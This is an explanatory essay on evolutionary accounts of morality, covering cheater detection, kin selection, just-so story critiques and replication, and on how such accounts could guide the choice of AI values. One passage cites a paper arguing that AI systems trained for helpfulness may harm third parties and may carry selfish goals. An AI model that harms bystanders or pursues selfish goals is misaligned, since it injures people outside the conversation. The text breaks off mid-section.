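# Adaptationist accounts of human morality and how much they can guide AI value design

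## What adaptationist accounts of morality say and where they could enter AI training

Adaptationist accounts of morality explain human moral feelings and judgements as products of natural selection. On this view, people resent cheats and care for their children because these dispositions solved recurring problems in ancestral social life, so ancestors who had them left more descendants than those who did not. In 1975 the biologist E. O. Wilson suggested taking ethics out of the hands of philosophers for a time and "biologicizing" it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* recounts. Since the late 1980s much of the work has come from evolutionary psychology, which explains mental mechanisms as adaptations to problems our ancestors faced. Critics reply that many of its explanations are just-so stories, which fit the known facts but have not been tested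 in a way that could prove them wrong.

Anyone who trains an AI system has to decide which values it should have and how training should produce them, a task called value design here. Some AI researchers are interested in adaptationist accounts of morality because a theory of where human values come from seems like it should help with this task. Whether it does depends on exactly what the theory claims, and the terms are easy to misuse.

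A single case can illustrate most adaptationist accounts of morality. A woman spends a day helping her neighbour mend his roof, on the understanding that he will help with hers the following week. When the week comes, he stays at home. He is a cheat in the sense used by the psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby. *Contractualist Moral Cognition* summarises their definition of a cheat as someone who takes a benefit without meeting the requirement attached to it. She is angry with him, and she also thinks he has done wrong.

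### Adaptations, by-products and two kinds of explanation

An adaptation is a trait that exists because selection favoured it for helping ancestors survive or reproduce. Buss, Haselton and colleagues (1998), in *Adaptations, Exaptations, and Spandrels*, add that the trait must be inherited and develop reliably, though it need not be present at birth (walking is not) and may need the right environment to appear. An adaptation also doesn't have to work every time. Fear of snakes can be an adaptation even though snakebite kills many people every year, because selection requires only that the trait's benefits outweighed its harms on average and that it did better than the available alternatives. So anger at cheats can be an adaptation even if the woman's outburst ends a useful friendship.

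The definition of an adaptation concerns a trait's history rather than its current effects. In the philosopher Elliott Sober's version, quoted in the handbook chapter *Adaptation*, a trait is an adaptation for some task if and only if it became common in a population because there was selection for it, and its advantage lay in helping with that task. An adaptation can therefore be harmful today, and a disposition that is useful today need not be an adaptation. Buss and colleagues describe the relevant past as a statistical aggregate of the selection pressures that built the trait, rather than one particular place and time, and it differs from trait to trait.

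A by-product is a trait that selection did not favour for its own effects but that accompanies a trait it did favour. Bones are white because they contain calcium, which selection presumably favoured because it made bones strong, while the whiteness had no benefit. Buss and colleagues also give the example of a reading lamp, whose bulb is designed to give light but also produces heat. Anger may have by-products too. People get furious at a vending machine that takes their coin and gives nothing back. The machine has taken a benefit without meeting the requirement, so it resembles a cheat closely enough to trigger anger, but our ancestors gained nothing from being angry at machines. If anger at human cheats is an adaptation, anger at the machine is plausibly its by-product.

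A trait such as anger can have both an ultimate and a proximate explanation. An ultimate explanation gives the reason selection favoured the trait, and a proximate explanation describes how it works in a living individual. *Evolutionary theory and the ultimate-proximate distinction in the human behavioral sciences* calls the two complementary and warns that writers on human behaviour have conflated them, including in work on the evolution of cooperation. "She is angry because he let her down" is a proximate explanation. Trivers (1971) gives an ultimate one in *The Evolution of Reciprocal Altruism*. He modelled how selection could favour helping others who may help in return, and he explained "moralistic aggression", gratitude, sympathy and parts of guilt as adaptations that regulate such exchanges.

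A more detailed account, which joins an ultimate explanation to a proximate one, comes from Sell, Sznycer and colleagues (2017), in *The grammar of anger*. Their ultimate claim is that anger evolved to bargain for better treatment. The proximate part is a quantity they call the welfare tradeoff ratio, which measures how much weight one person gives to another's welfare when the two conflict. For a person X deciding about a person Y, it is the threshold value of

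benefit to X ÷ cost to Y

above which X will go ahead and impose the cost. Someone with a ratio of one half toward you will cost you 2 in order to gain 1, but will not cost you 9 in order to gain 4, since four ninths is less than a half. Now put those last numbers on the roof. Staying at home is worth 4 to the neighbour and costs the woman 9. A neighbour whose ratio toward her was one half would have come. He did not come, so his ratio must be lower than that, and if one half is what she felt entitled to, the theory has her anger switching on at the gap between the ratio she expected and the one he has just revealed.

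It follows that anger should rise when the cost to the victim is larger, when the offender's benefit is smaller, and when the offender knew whom he was harming. Sell and colleagues tested these predictions, and three more about what people say in arguments, with 23 experiments in the United States, Australia, Turkey, Romania and India, and among the Shuar, who hunt and garden in the Ecuadorian Amazon. The participants read short scenarios and judged how angry someone would be. The predicted pattern appeared in all six populations. The theory also explains why an apology can be powerful without compensation, because in this theory anger serves to change how the offender will weigh the victim's interests from then on.

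That is good evidence about how people in very different societies expect anger to work. It bears less directly on the ultimate claim, because nobody observed anger helping an ancestor reproduce, and a history of selection has to be inferred from how well the mechanism fits. Without that inference, the finding is a behavioural regularity, a pattern in what people judge or do, with no claim about why it exists. The regularity will be enough for some purposes in AI.

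A mismatch arises when a trait that worked in ancestral conditions misfires in present ones. Robertson, Shariff and Van Bavel (2024), in *Morality in the anthropocene*, argue that the internet creates such a mismatch for moral feeling. They think human responses to wrongdoing evolved in small groups, where the wrongdoer was somebody's neighbour. Online, nearly six billion people can come across an unnaturally large number of extreme wrongs committed by strangers. This scale, they say, wears out compassion for victims and increases the public shaming of offenders. The woman with the leaking roof is angry with one man, who can apologise to her, whereas a person scrolling through a feed has hundreds of offenders to be angry with, most of whom will never know of the anger or have any reason to answer it.

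### Three claims about what evolved

"Morality evolved" can mean at least three things, and writers often slide between them.

1. The capacity for moral judgement evolved as an adaptation. The woman does not only feel anger; she judges that her neighbour ought to have come, and such judgements can move people to act. Selection favoured this ability, on the usual story, because it made groups more cohesive and cooperative.
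2. Particular moral contents evolved. Selection shaped what people judge to be right or wrong, for example that cheats deserve punishment or that family comes first, perhaps by way of emotions that then left their mark on cultural rules.
3. Morality is a by-product of other capacities, or a cultural invention. People make moral judgements because they are intelligent, reflective and social, and selection favoured those general abilities without favouring moral judgement as such.

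The truth of one does not settle the others, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Even if the capacity for moral judgement is an adaptation, people might reach some of their moral conclusions by reasoning that selection did not direct, much as they reach conclusions in physics. If the capacity is instead a by-product, evolved emotions such as resentment could still have influenced the content of moral judgements ever since people began to make them. Evolution uncontroversially played some part in morality, since humans are evolved animals, but that is a far weaker claim than saying that moral judgement is an adaptation.

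Machery and Mallon (2010), in *Evolution of Morality*, distinguished three versions of the thesis that morality evolved. They judged two of them fairly well supported but unlikely to matter much to philosophy, and found no empirical support for the strongest version, which would matter to philosophers. A 2016 paper with the same title explains that, on their view, the evidence shows at most that a general capacity for norms evolved, which would cover table manners as well as murder, and does not show that evolution produced moral thinking as a distinct kind. *Social interdependencies* (2026) takes a much bolder position. It traces morality back to the care of offspring, attributes it to many species, and treats the human version as wider in reach but not fundamentally different.

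These two positions are less opposed than they look because they use different definitions of morality. *Social interdependencies* works with a "minimal morality" of actions that an animal experiences as obligations, whereas Machery and Mallon were asking about something much more specific. *Questioning origins* finds similar differences throughout the field: primatologists tend to use "morality" to mean helpful behaviour, psychologists to mean emotions and cognition, and philosophers to mean acting on reasons. A claim can therefore have plenty of evidence under the primatologists' meaning but almost none under the philosophers'. *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* offers a philosophical alternative for at least part of the subject. It argues that people may use general capacities, trained by culture and reflection, to discover ethical truths in roughly the way they discover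 mathematical ones, and that nothing in the sciences rules this out.

These differences matter in practice to someone designing an AI system. The claim that people evolved to make moral judgements of some kind offers no guidance on which judgements a machine should make. The claim that the content of those judgements also evolved does offer some, so it is the most tempting of the three to use and the one that most needs checking. If moral rules are largely cultural inventions, a designer would learn more from the history of institutions than from human evolution in the Pleistocene.

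### Where an evolutionary claim could enter value design

Developers train large language models, such as those behind current chatbots, in two broad stages. During pretraining, a model predicts the next word or word fragment across an enormous amount of mostly human text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right continuation more likely. The model learns grammar and facts this way, along with much of what people have written about cheats and neighbours. During post-training, developers shape the model's behaviour by giving it examples of good answers, training it on written principles, or rewarding answers that people or automated graders score highly. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) examined models' internal activity using moral foundations theory, the proposal by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt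 and colleagues that moral judgement grows from a few innate concerns such as care, loyalty and purity. Each concern corresponded to a distinct pattern of activity. The patterns emerged in pretraining, and post-training selectively rewired them. Adjusting them changed the models' moral behaviour in predictable ways. So whatever natural selection did to human moral feeling can reach a model through human writing, although the model has no evolutionary ancestors of its own.

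An evolutionary claim could affect the work at four points.

Adaptationist accounts could most obviously enter AI training in the choice of which values to aim at. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that AI systems undergo selection for helpfulness to users, so the practical danger is a system that harms third parties while trying to help, rather than one with selfish goals. It concludes that designers must supply moral guardrails, meaning trained refusals of requests that breach accepted ethical norms. It gives guardrails priority over curbs on selfishness because of its evolutionary premise. If selection for helpfulness does not reliably keep selfish goals out of a trained model, designers also need to aim at values that curb selfishness.

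A designer might instead leave the list of values unchanged and shape the reward or the learning process. *Against Coercion* (2026) appeals to convergent evolution, in which separate lineages facing similar pressures develop similar traits. It argues that if AI development resembles human evolution in the relevant respects, AI systems could acquire a moral sense of their own that includes a robust disposition to care for humanity, and that this could keep them aligned more stably than filters added from outside. The argument depends heavily on which similarities count as relevant.

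There is also a more basic dispute about what evolution gave humans. Sotala's *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* treats human values as mental representations that encode the brain's value function, a reinforcement learning term for an estimate of how much future reward to expect from a situation. A participant in the forum exchange *Could you clarify what you mean by values not being "hack after evolutionary hack"?* goes further and holds that values are mostly learned from simple signals, with little detailed genetic machinery behind them. On that view, the woman might have learned her anger at her neighbour from more basic rewards and disappointments, and a designer hoping to reproduce human values should study the signals and the learning instead of copying a catalogue of adaptations.

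Designers could also use evolutionary claims to decide which human judgements to discount. Suppose a company asks thousands of people how harshly a chatbot should condemn a stranger's misdeed it finds online, and plans to reward the model for agreeing with them. If Robertson and colleagues are right about mismatch, the raters' severity comes partly from a response that suited small groups, and the company has a reason to give those ratings less weight. This reasoning is risky because a designer can call almost any inconvenient intuition a mismatch. Some philosophers raise a more general worry. Sharon Street, for example, argues that selection's deep influence on human values is a problem for the view that those values track independent moral truths.

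Finally, adaptationist accounts could help measure what a model values after training. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave models from most major providers survey questions based on Haidt's theory and compared their answers with those of a nationally representative human sample. The models differed from one another and from the people, and the differences grew as the models became more capable. This use depends least on evolutionary claims, because the comparison needs questions that pick out real differences in moral judgement and would remain valid even if the concerns in Haidt's theory turned out to be learned rather than innate.

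People get angry at cheats, and this anger once benefited those who felt it. Facts like these cannot establish by themselves that an AI ought to share the anger or act on it. Philosophers often call the attempt to derive a value from purely factual statements the naturalistic fallacy. *On the Naturalistic Fallacy* argues that the study of how values originate can avoid this fallacy and still have a role in questions of moral validity.

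Evolutionary claims can therefore supply at most the factual premises, and a designer must always add an ethical one. Some mistakes in the factual premises do more harm than others. A survey built on a doubtful theory gives muddled results, which a later survey can correct. But if designers use a false claim about evolutionary mismatch to dismiss what thousands of people said they wanted, a widely used system could end up with values that hardly anyone would have chosen. What evidence should a designer require before relying on an evolutionary claim about morality?

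## How evolutionary claims about the mind are tested, and the just-so story objection

Before relying on an evolutionary claim, a designer should check whether it has passed a test it could have failed. Nobody can observe how selection shaped our ancestors' tempers, so the tests have to use living people.

Evolutionary psychologists recommend starting with a problem that ancestors must have met repeatedly, then using evolutionary theory to work out what a mental mechanism would have to do to solve it. From that design, the researcher predicts something that nobody has yet observed, ideally something that other theories give no reason to expect, and tests the prediction with an experiment. If the prediction succeeds, the researcher still has to check whether a rival explanation could account for the result. Cosmides (1989), in *The logic of social exchange*, contrasts this order with a "speculative"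 approach, in which someone discovers a mechanism and then wonders what it was for. The order matters because it is easy to think up an ancestral use for a behaviour that is already known.

Researchers can test some claims about the evolutionary past by checking what they predict about the present. For example, one hypothesis holds that pregnancy sickness protects the foetus from toxins and germs in food, while another holds that it is a by-product of hormones. If it is protective, women should develop aversions to the riskiest foods in the first trimester, when the foetus is most vulnerable. The hormonal hypothesis gives no particular reason to expect this pattern. Researchers can therefore help test the protective hypothesis by asking pregnant women which foods they can't bear to eat.

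### Catching cheats with four cards

The best-known use of this method on a moral subject is a set of experiments about cheating. The ancestral problem is the one faced by the woman with the leaking roof, who gave a day's work to a neighbour who gave nothing back. If people like her could not tell such neighbours from honest ones, they would keep mending other people's roofs for free, and selection would work against anyone disposed to swap favours. In models from evolutionary game theory, too, a disposition to exchange can last only if those who have it detect cheats and take their future favours elsewhere (Cosmides, Barrett and Tooby, 2010, *Adaptive specializations, social exchange, and the evolution of human intelligence*). Cosmides and Tooby therefore predicted that people have mental procedures specialised for exchange, including one that looks for cheats.

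To test this, Cosmides borrowed a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Participants see four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show A, B, 2 and 5. Participants are given the rule that a card with an A on one side has a 2 on the other, and must say which cards they need to turn over to find out whether it is true. The answer is A and 5, because only a card with an A and no 2 can break the rule. Turning over the 2 doesn't help, because the rule allows any letter on the other side. More than 80% of people fail, according to *Does the selection task detect cheater detection?* (Sperber and Girotto, 2002), and most of those who fail choose A and 2, or A alone.

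Participants can do much better when the subject matter changes. Suppose the cards represent four people in a bar and show beer, Coke, 24 years and 16 years, and the rule says that beer drinkers must be over 18. The correct choice is the beer card and the 16 years card, and more than half of participants usually solve problems of this kind. In the 1980s many psychologists attributed this to familiarity, arguing that people know about under-age drinking and so can easily remember what a violation looks like.

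To separate the effects of familiarity and exchange, Cosmides used rules that no Harvard student could have come across before. One rule was that if a man eats cassava root, he must have a tattoo on his face. In one version of the story, cassava root was a prized aphrodisiac, and the tribe allowed it only to men who had earned the tattoo. In the other, the rule just described a pattern. Men with tattoos lived in a different place from men without them, and perhaps everyone ate whatever was most available. The rule had the same wording in both stories, but only the first made it what Cosmides calls a social contract, in which someone must meet a requirement to be entitled to a benefit.

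The 24 participants in each experiment each solved four problems. When the rule was a social contract, 75% chose the two cards that could expose a cheat, which were the man eating cassava root and the man without a tattoo. With a descriptive story, 21% chose the corresponding cards. For a descriptive rule about transport, a familiar subject, the figure was 46%, still lower than for the social contract, even though that described the customs of an imaginary tribe. In a second experiment, the social contract was a private trade between two people instead of a tribal law, and 71% chose correctly for the trade, compared with 25% for the unfamiliar descriptive rule.

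Exchange stories might still simply help people think logically, because in both experiments the cards that could expose a cheat were also the logically correct ones. Cosmides tested this by reversing the rule to "If a man has a tattoo on his face, he eats cassava root." Taken literally, only a tattooed man who eats something else can break that rule, but someone looking for cheats should choose the same two cards as before.

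| Card | Logic, original rule | Logic, switched rule | Search for cheats, either rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eats cassava root | turn | leave | turn |
| Eats molo nuts | leave | turn | leave |
| Has a tattoo | leave | turn | leave |
| Has no tattoo | turn | leave | turn |

With the switched law, 67% of participants chose the cheat-hunting pair and only one of the 24 chose the logical pair. With a switched private trade, 75% chose the cheat-hunting pair and nobody chose the logical pair. Nobody would expect these choices if people were reasoning by logic or familiarity. Across all four experiments, only one person gave the equivalent answer to any other kind of problem.

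### The rival explanation from relevance theory

Sperber, Cara and Girotto (1995), in *Relevance Theory explains the Selection Task*, offered an explanation that doesn't require a cheater detector. According to relevance theory, a listener assumes that a remark is worth the effort of understanding it, draws the consequences that come to mind most easily, and stops when the remark seems relevant enough. In their example, a man wants the next train to Manchester. "5:30" is more useful to him than "some time after 4:00", and much easier to understand than "7500 seconds after 3:25". They argue that people treat the rule in the card task the same way, drawing whatever consequences come easily and choosing the cards that would test them, with no further reasoning.

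If so, people should solve the puzzle whenever the story draws their attention to the case that would break the rule, even if nobody in the story could cheat. Sperber and colleagues tested this with a story about an invented principality whose prince boasts that everyone of working age there has a job. The case that would prove him wrong is easy to picture and has a familiar name, unemployment. About 70% of participants chose the right cards, although the story contained no exchange. When the prince instead said that people over 65 do not have jobs, only 25% chose correctly.

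The same rule can also produce different choices. Girotto, Kemmelmeier and colleagues (2001), in *Inept reasoners or pragmatic virtuosos?*, used a rule that travellers to East Africa must have a cholera immunisation. When the rule was in force, 62% of participants chose the cards that could reveal a traveller who had broken it. When the story said that the rule had lapsed and that some clients of a travel agency did not know this, 15% did. Most people instead chose the traveller to East Africa and the immunised client, who might have had an unnecessary injection. Sperber and Girotto accept that a cheater detector could explain the drop, since nobody can cheat on a rule that has lapsed, but they add that only relevance explains why people then chose that pair.

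Fiddick, Cosmides and Tooby (2000), in *No interpretation without representation*, replied that when two mental systems respond to the same input, the more specialised one should override the other, a principle they call pre-emptive specificity. Relevance might therefore guide people through most card problems, but the cheater detector would take over when a problem involved exchange. Sperber and Girotto objected that the two systems cannot compete in this way, because participants have to understand the story before they can recognise an exchange in it, and by then understanding it has already suggested an answer.

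Sperber and Girotto also found a fault in the instructions. Some earlier experiments had told participants, in some form, to look for cheaters, which could explain why they did. Sperber and Girotto wrote a story in which tourists give islanders tomato sauce in return for bracelets, and gave it to two groups of 30 people. One group was asked only to check whether the islanders and tourists had respected the rule. Nobody in that group chose the pair of cards that would reveal cheating, and 63% chose the cards that could reveal a completed exchange. The other group's instructions also mentioned tourists whom the islanders might have cheated, and 57% of that group chose the pair that would reveal cheating. When Sperber and Girotto made cheating easier, by having the tourists promise to send a picture after they got home, 17% chose that pair without the mention of cheating and 47% with it. They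 concluded that nobody had yet tested Cosmides's hypothesis.

They also had an explanation for the switched-rule results. Someone who hears "If you give me your watch, I'll give you $10" normally takes it to work in both directions, so that anyone who gets the $10 owes the watch. A participant who understands the rule this way will choose the two cards that could reveal a cheater, without needing a special mental mechanism for exchange.

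Cosmides and colleagues answered in 2010 with experiments whose versions differed only slightly. In the first, a tribal law said that anyone going out at night must tie a piece of red volcanic rock around the ankle. Students had to say whether anyone had broken the law, with no mention of cheating. Most students enjoy going out at night, and 80% solved this version. When the law applied to staying at home, 52% solved it, and when it applied to taking out the garbage, 44% did. These results count against another rival, the permission schema theory of Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak, according to which people should be equally good at checking any rule that allows an action only on some condition.

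Another experiment kept the same rule but varied who might have broken it. Pupils could attend a good high school only if they lived in the town that paid for it, and participants checked documents that four volunteers had processed. When the volunteers were mothers who had handled their own children's papers, 68% of participants solved the problem. The figure was 45% when the volunteers wanted revenge on their supervisor and might assign pupils wrongly to cause chaos, and 27% when they were absent-minded old ladies who might have made honest mistakes. A larger version separately varied whether the volunteers stood to benefit, intended to break the rule, and could easily do so. With all three factors present, 64% of participants succeeded, compared with 46% with two factors and 26% with one or none.

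A cheater detector should behave like this, since an honest mistake doesn't suggest that someone will cheat in the future. Relevance theorists can reply that a mother with a motive makes a violation more interesting, and Sperber and Girotto had already produced a similar result. In their story about a company that sells a dubious insomnia cure by post, 44% of participants chose the cards that could reveal a cheated customer, although the instructions did not mention cheating. Cosmides and colleagues argue that a violation should be most interesting when people intend to cheat despite precautions, yet their participants did worse on that version than when cheating was easy. This is a good argument, but it relies on a guess about what participants find interesting, which relevance theory has no scale for measuring.

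So the evidence favours some special sensitivity to people who might be cheating, but it is unclear how much of this comes from understanding the story. The evidence is less informative about where the sensitivity came from. Cosmides acknowledged in 1989 that the experiments did not test how it develops in an individual. She and her colleagues later cited evidence that people show the same pattern of results in every culture tested, including the Shiwiar of the Ecuadorian Amazon, that children can detect cheats at three or four, and that brain damage can impair reasoning about exchange while sparing reasoning about safety precautions. These findings make it unlikely that people learn the sensitivity late and only from their local culture. But children everywhere grow up among people who trade favours and sometimes cheat, so early learning from this universal experience could produce much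 of the same pattern. The brain damage is even weaker evidence that the sensitivity evolved, because learning can also produce specialised brain areas.

### Spandrels, birds and the matching problem

Some critics think the whole approach has a deeper fault. In *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, Gould and Lewontin (1979) complained that biologists divide an organism into separate traits and make up an adaptive story for each one. If a trait looks imperfect, the biologists explain the imperfection as a compromise between adaptations, so no observation ever counts against adaptation itself. To illustrate what this habit misses, Gould and Lewontin used the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice, the tapering triangular spaces left over when a builder sets a dome on rounded arches. The mosaics in them fit so well that a visitor might suppose the architect wanted the spaces for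 the mosaics, but the spaces are a by-product of the arches. Gould had already called such explanations "just-so stories" in 1978, after Kipling's tales, such as the one about how the leopard got his spots.

Evolutionary psychologists reply that they make predictions before collecting the data, as Cosmides did with the switched rules, and that a story that leads to a new and risky prediction is an ordinary hypothesis. They add that by-product explanations need evidence too. In their paper on adaptations and spandrels, Buss and colleagues insisted that anyone who calls a trait a by-product should be able to say what it is a by-product of.

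The card experiments are a rare case where the critics have done that. Sperber and Girotto regard the ability to understand what other people communicate as an evolved mechanism. If they are right, success at catching cheats in the card experiments is a spandrel of that ability. Both sides are therefore adaptationists who disagree about which adaptation explains the results. So a designer who reads that a moral skill "evolved" cannot assume that selection favoured that particular skill.

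In *Adapting Minds* (2005), the philosopher David Buller criticized the first step of the method, describing the ancestral problem. All male birds have to attract females, but different species do it in different ways, so the general problem doesn't reveal the particular solution. Similarly, Buller argued, we know that our ancestors had to find mates, but we know too little about their circumstances to say what specific problems this posed. The psychologist David Buss replied that Buller writes confidently about the evolved functions of bird behaviour, although we know even less about the lives of ancestral birds. Buss added that researchers can propose several versions of the ancestral problem and use data to choose between them. Buller's objection probably has more force for some problems than others. The prediction about switched rules needed only the fairly thin description that some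 people take and don't give back.

Buller also observed that experiments can test only particular hypotheses within evolutionary psychology, not the field as a whole. Timothy Ketelaar and Bruce Ellis had already built a defence around this point in 2000, using the work of the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos. Lakatos held that a research programme has a core of assumptions that scientists do not test directly, surrounded by more specific hypotheses that they do. The programme is progressive if it keeps leading to new predictions that turn out to be true, and it degenerates if its supporters keep revising it to fit results that contradict it. Jaime Confer and colleagues (2010) similarly argued that evolutionary hypotheses are testable and that some have failed.

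Judging a research programme by its overall record is a reasonable way to decide whether a field deserves funding, but it is much less help to an AI designer, who has to rely on one particular claim. A healthy programme can contain many false hypotheses, and its successes in explaining how people respond to cheating are very little evidence about whether it is right about, for example, purity.

The philosopher Subrena Smith doubts that even a successful prediction can establish an evolutionary explanation. In *Is Evolutionary Psychology Possible?*, Smith (2019) describes a "matching problem", which is that a present-day mechanism might resemble an ancestral one without having descended from it. To explain someone's present behaviour by ancestral selection, a researcher would have to show that the mechanism behind it existed in ancestors, was inherited from them, and still serves the function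 for which it was selected. Ways of reasoning, unlike skulls, leave no fossils. In a summary for Prosocial World (2020), Smith calls the problem irresolvable and concludes that true evolutionary explanations of contemporary human behaviour are not possible.

A reply on the same site, Prosocial World's *Is evolutionary psychology impossible*, points out that if Smith were right, the hypotheses would be untestable but not necessarily false. Their untestability also would not be evidence for the alternative Smith seems to prefer, a mind that relies mostly on general-purpose learning. Other defenders say that historical sciences never observe their subject directly. Geologists did not see the asteroid that struck at the end of the age of the dinosaurs, but they accept that it struck because this explains the evidence better than anything else.

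The comparison is fair only up to a point, because the asteroid left a crater and a layer of unusual metal in rocks around the world. The evidence for a mental mechanism is indirect: its presence in unrelated societies, in young children or in other primates, and a design that fits the ancestral problem too closely to be due to chance. Smith asks for more certainty than most historical sciences can provide. But many published claims about evolved moral psychology rest on only one or two of these kinds of evidence, and the matching problem is a serious objection to those claims.

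Smith's argument is especially strong against claims of mismatch. In *The matching problem for evolutionary psychiatry*, Maung extends it to the view that some mental disorders are mismatches between evolved mechanisms and modern conditions. Anyone who says that a response misfires today has to know what it evolved to do. The company that wants to discount its raters' severity towards strangers online, on the ground that such severity suited small groups, is making a mismatch claim.

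### Whether the findings hold up

A prediction tests a hypothesis only if researchers cannot keep adjusting the analysis until the prediction succeeds. The dispute about women's preferences across the menstrual cycle shows that this can be hard to ensure. Several well-known studies reported that women find masculine men more attractive around ovulation, and researchers explained this shift as an adaptation that helps women get good genes for their children. In 2014 two teams pooled the available studies. Kelly Gildersleeve and colleagues concluded that the shift was real, but Wendy Wood and colleagues found little sign of it.

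Critics drew attention to the number of choices that the researchers had been free to make. They could count the fertile days in different ways, exclude different women, and look at preferences for brief affairs or for long relationships. Each choice is another chance of finding something. Suppose a researcher runs 20 independent analyses on pure noise, and each has a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance of at least one false positive is

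1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

Real analyses of the same data overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but still far above 5%. Benedict Jones and colleagues (2018) later followed 584 women, measured their hormones repeatedly, and found no compelling evidence that their preference for masculine faces changed with their hormone levels. This hypothesis, at least, was not a just-so story, because it made a definite prediction and a large study counted against it. But by then it had circulated for about two decades, and a designer who trusted the early papers would have been misled.

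Replication problems extend well beyond evolutionary psychology. The Open Science Collaboration (2015) repeated 100 studies from three leading psychology journals. While 97% of the original studies had reported a statistically significant result, only 36% of the repeats did, and the effects were on average about half as large. Half of the cognitive psychology findings were significant again, but only a quarter of those in social psychology, which includes much of the research on moral behaviour. Many Labs 2 (2018) then retested 28 findings on about 15,000 people from 36 countries and territories. Fifteen (54%) produced a significant effect in the original direction. Results varied fairly little from place to place, and findings that failed to replicate generally failed everywhere.

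Larger studies have raised doubts about three findings related to morality: that infants prefer helpful characters, that disgust makes moral judgements harsher, and that pictures of watching eyes make people more generous. A single striking experiment should therefore not persuade anyone very much, even if it comes with a good evolutionary story. These doubts do not show that evolutionary claims are less reliable than other claims in psychology.

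In *AI Safety and Reproducibility*, Sarma, Hay and Safron (2017) considered AI systems that begin with a rough model of human values and refine it by watching what people do. A more accurate starting model would let such a system learn from fewer examples, and so make fewer harmful mistakes while learning. But if designers take the starting model from psychology and neuroscience, they also take on whatever errors those fields contain. Sarma and colleagues therefore proposed a targeted effort to identify and replicate the "linchpin results" about human values, those on which whole bodies of other work depend. Researchers would nominate studies on an open, wiki-style platform and debate which to repeat first.

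Nobody appears to have carried out this programme. General replication projects have covered some of the ground, though they did not choose studies based on what an AI developer might rely on. Many Labs 2, for example, confirmed that people judge different versions of the trolley problem differently, but did not confirm that copying out a story of wrongdoing makes cleaning products more appealing.

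Sarma and colleagues recognise that replication would not settle everything. Their proposal also covers "linchpin" controversies, such as whether emotions are innate programmes or largely constructed through social learning, where the two sides often disagree about what the findings mean. The card experiments present the same difficulty. Cosmides and colleagues say that most reasoning researchers now accept that social exchange changes how people perform on the task, but repeating the cassava experiment would not explain why it does.

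### Four questions to ask of an evolutionary claim

A designer can sort through most of these difficulties by asking four questions of any evolutionary claim about morality.

1. **Does the behaviour replicate?** If it doesn't, there is nothing for an evolutionary story to explain. It helps to ask exactly which behaviour has held up. People do well on many card problems about cheating, but the tomato sauce experiment suggests that they do not automatically look for cheats in every trade.

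2. **Is it found across societies?** A pattern that appears only among students at rich universities may be a local custom. Finding it among the Shiwiar as well counts against that, though people everywhere might also learn the same thing from similar experiences.

3. **Does the evidence separate adaptation from by-product or learning?** This requires a result that one explanation predicts and the others do not. The switched rules were an attempt to provide one, and the argument since then has largely been about whether they succeeded.

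4. **Would the design choice change if the evolutionary explanation were false?** Suppose a developer is building an assistant that helps people to check contracts. The finding that people often overlook violations when they don't suspect anybody of cheating is a good reason for the assistant to point out innocent-looking ones, and it remains a good reason whether the blind spot is an adaptation, a by-product of understanding stories or something people learned at school. The company that wants to discount its raters' severity is in a different position. Its argument depends on what moral anger was for, and if that history is wrong, it has lost its reason for overruling them.

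## Care for offspring and relatives

The theory of family care is the most precise in the evolutionary study of morality. It also underlies the best-known proposal for copying an evolved value into machines, Geoffrey Hinton's call to give AI "maternal instincts".

A parent who goes hungry so that a child can eat pays a cost for another's benefit, and it is not obvious how selection could favour that. The biologist William Hamilton worked out an answer in 1964. A gene can spread by making its carrier help other bodies that contain copies of the same gene, a process called kin selection. Hamilton's rule gives the condition under which selection favours the help:

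r × b > c

Here c is the cost to the helper and b is the benefit to the recipient, both measured in expected offspring. The relatedness r is the chance that the recipient carries a copy of a given gene of the helper's because both inherited it from a recent common ancestor. For a full sibling r is 1/2, because the parent who gave the helper the gene had an even chance of passing it to the sibling too. For a first cousin, the helper must have inherited the gene from the parent related to the cousin, that parent's brother or sister must also carry it, and that brother or sister must have passed it to the cousin. Each of these has a chance of 1/2, so r is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/8.

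Suppose that by helping someone, a woman would have one fewer child and the other person would have three more. If the other person is her sister, relatedness times benefit (r × b) is 1.5, which is more than the one child she gives up, so selection favours helping. If it is her cousin, r × b is only 0.375, and selection would favour helping only if the cousin gained more than eight children. People usually do more for a daughter than for a sister, even though r is the same for both. A small child depends on help in a way that a grown sister does not, so the same effort produces a larger b.

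A brain can approximate Hamilton's rule without calculating it. As *Does Facial Resemblance Enhance Cooperation?* explains, restricting help to close kin requires some way of telling kin from others, but a rough cue is enough. Some rodents treat relatives differently from non-relatives even when they grew up apart, apparently recognising them by smell or appearance. Humans and other primates seem to rely mostly on who spent time with whom. *Family ties* describes how a child can identify siblings through its mother, since any baby she cares for is probably a full sibling or a maternal half-sibling. For most of our ancestors, a tendency to feel warmly towards such people, and towards those they grew up with, would have approximated Hamilton's rule. This tendency also leads to predictable mistakes, for instance when unrelated children grow up in one house, and researchers have used those mistakes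 to test for it.

### How people recognise their siblings

In *The architecture of human kin detection* (2007), Debra Lieberman, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides tested two signs that someone is a sibling in about 600 people. The signs were how many years a person had lived with the sibling while growing up and whether the person had seen their mother caring for the sibling as a newborn. Normally only the older of two siblings can have seen that. Participants reported how many favours they did for the sibling, whether they would donate a kidney to them, how disgusting they found the idea of sex with them, and how wrong they thought it was for any brother and sister to have sex.

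If seeing the mother with a newborn is the better sign of kinship, then older siblings should have little need of the other sign, years of living together. The three researchers found that those years predicted help, disgust and moral condemnation among people who had not seen the sibling as a newborn, but made little difference among those who had. Familiarity alone has trouble explaining this, because two siblings who share a house for twelve years have had the same amount of time together. The finding isn't decisive, since parents often ask older children to look after babies, and this could create a bond by itself. The data were also self-reports, and nobody can assign siblings at random.

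The link to moral judgement is interesting for value design because people's views on what strangers may do seem to depend partly on their own childhood living arrangements, which hardly anyone would give as a reason for those views.

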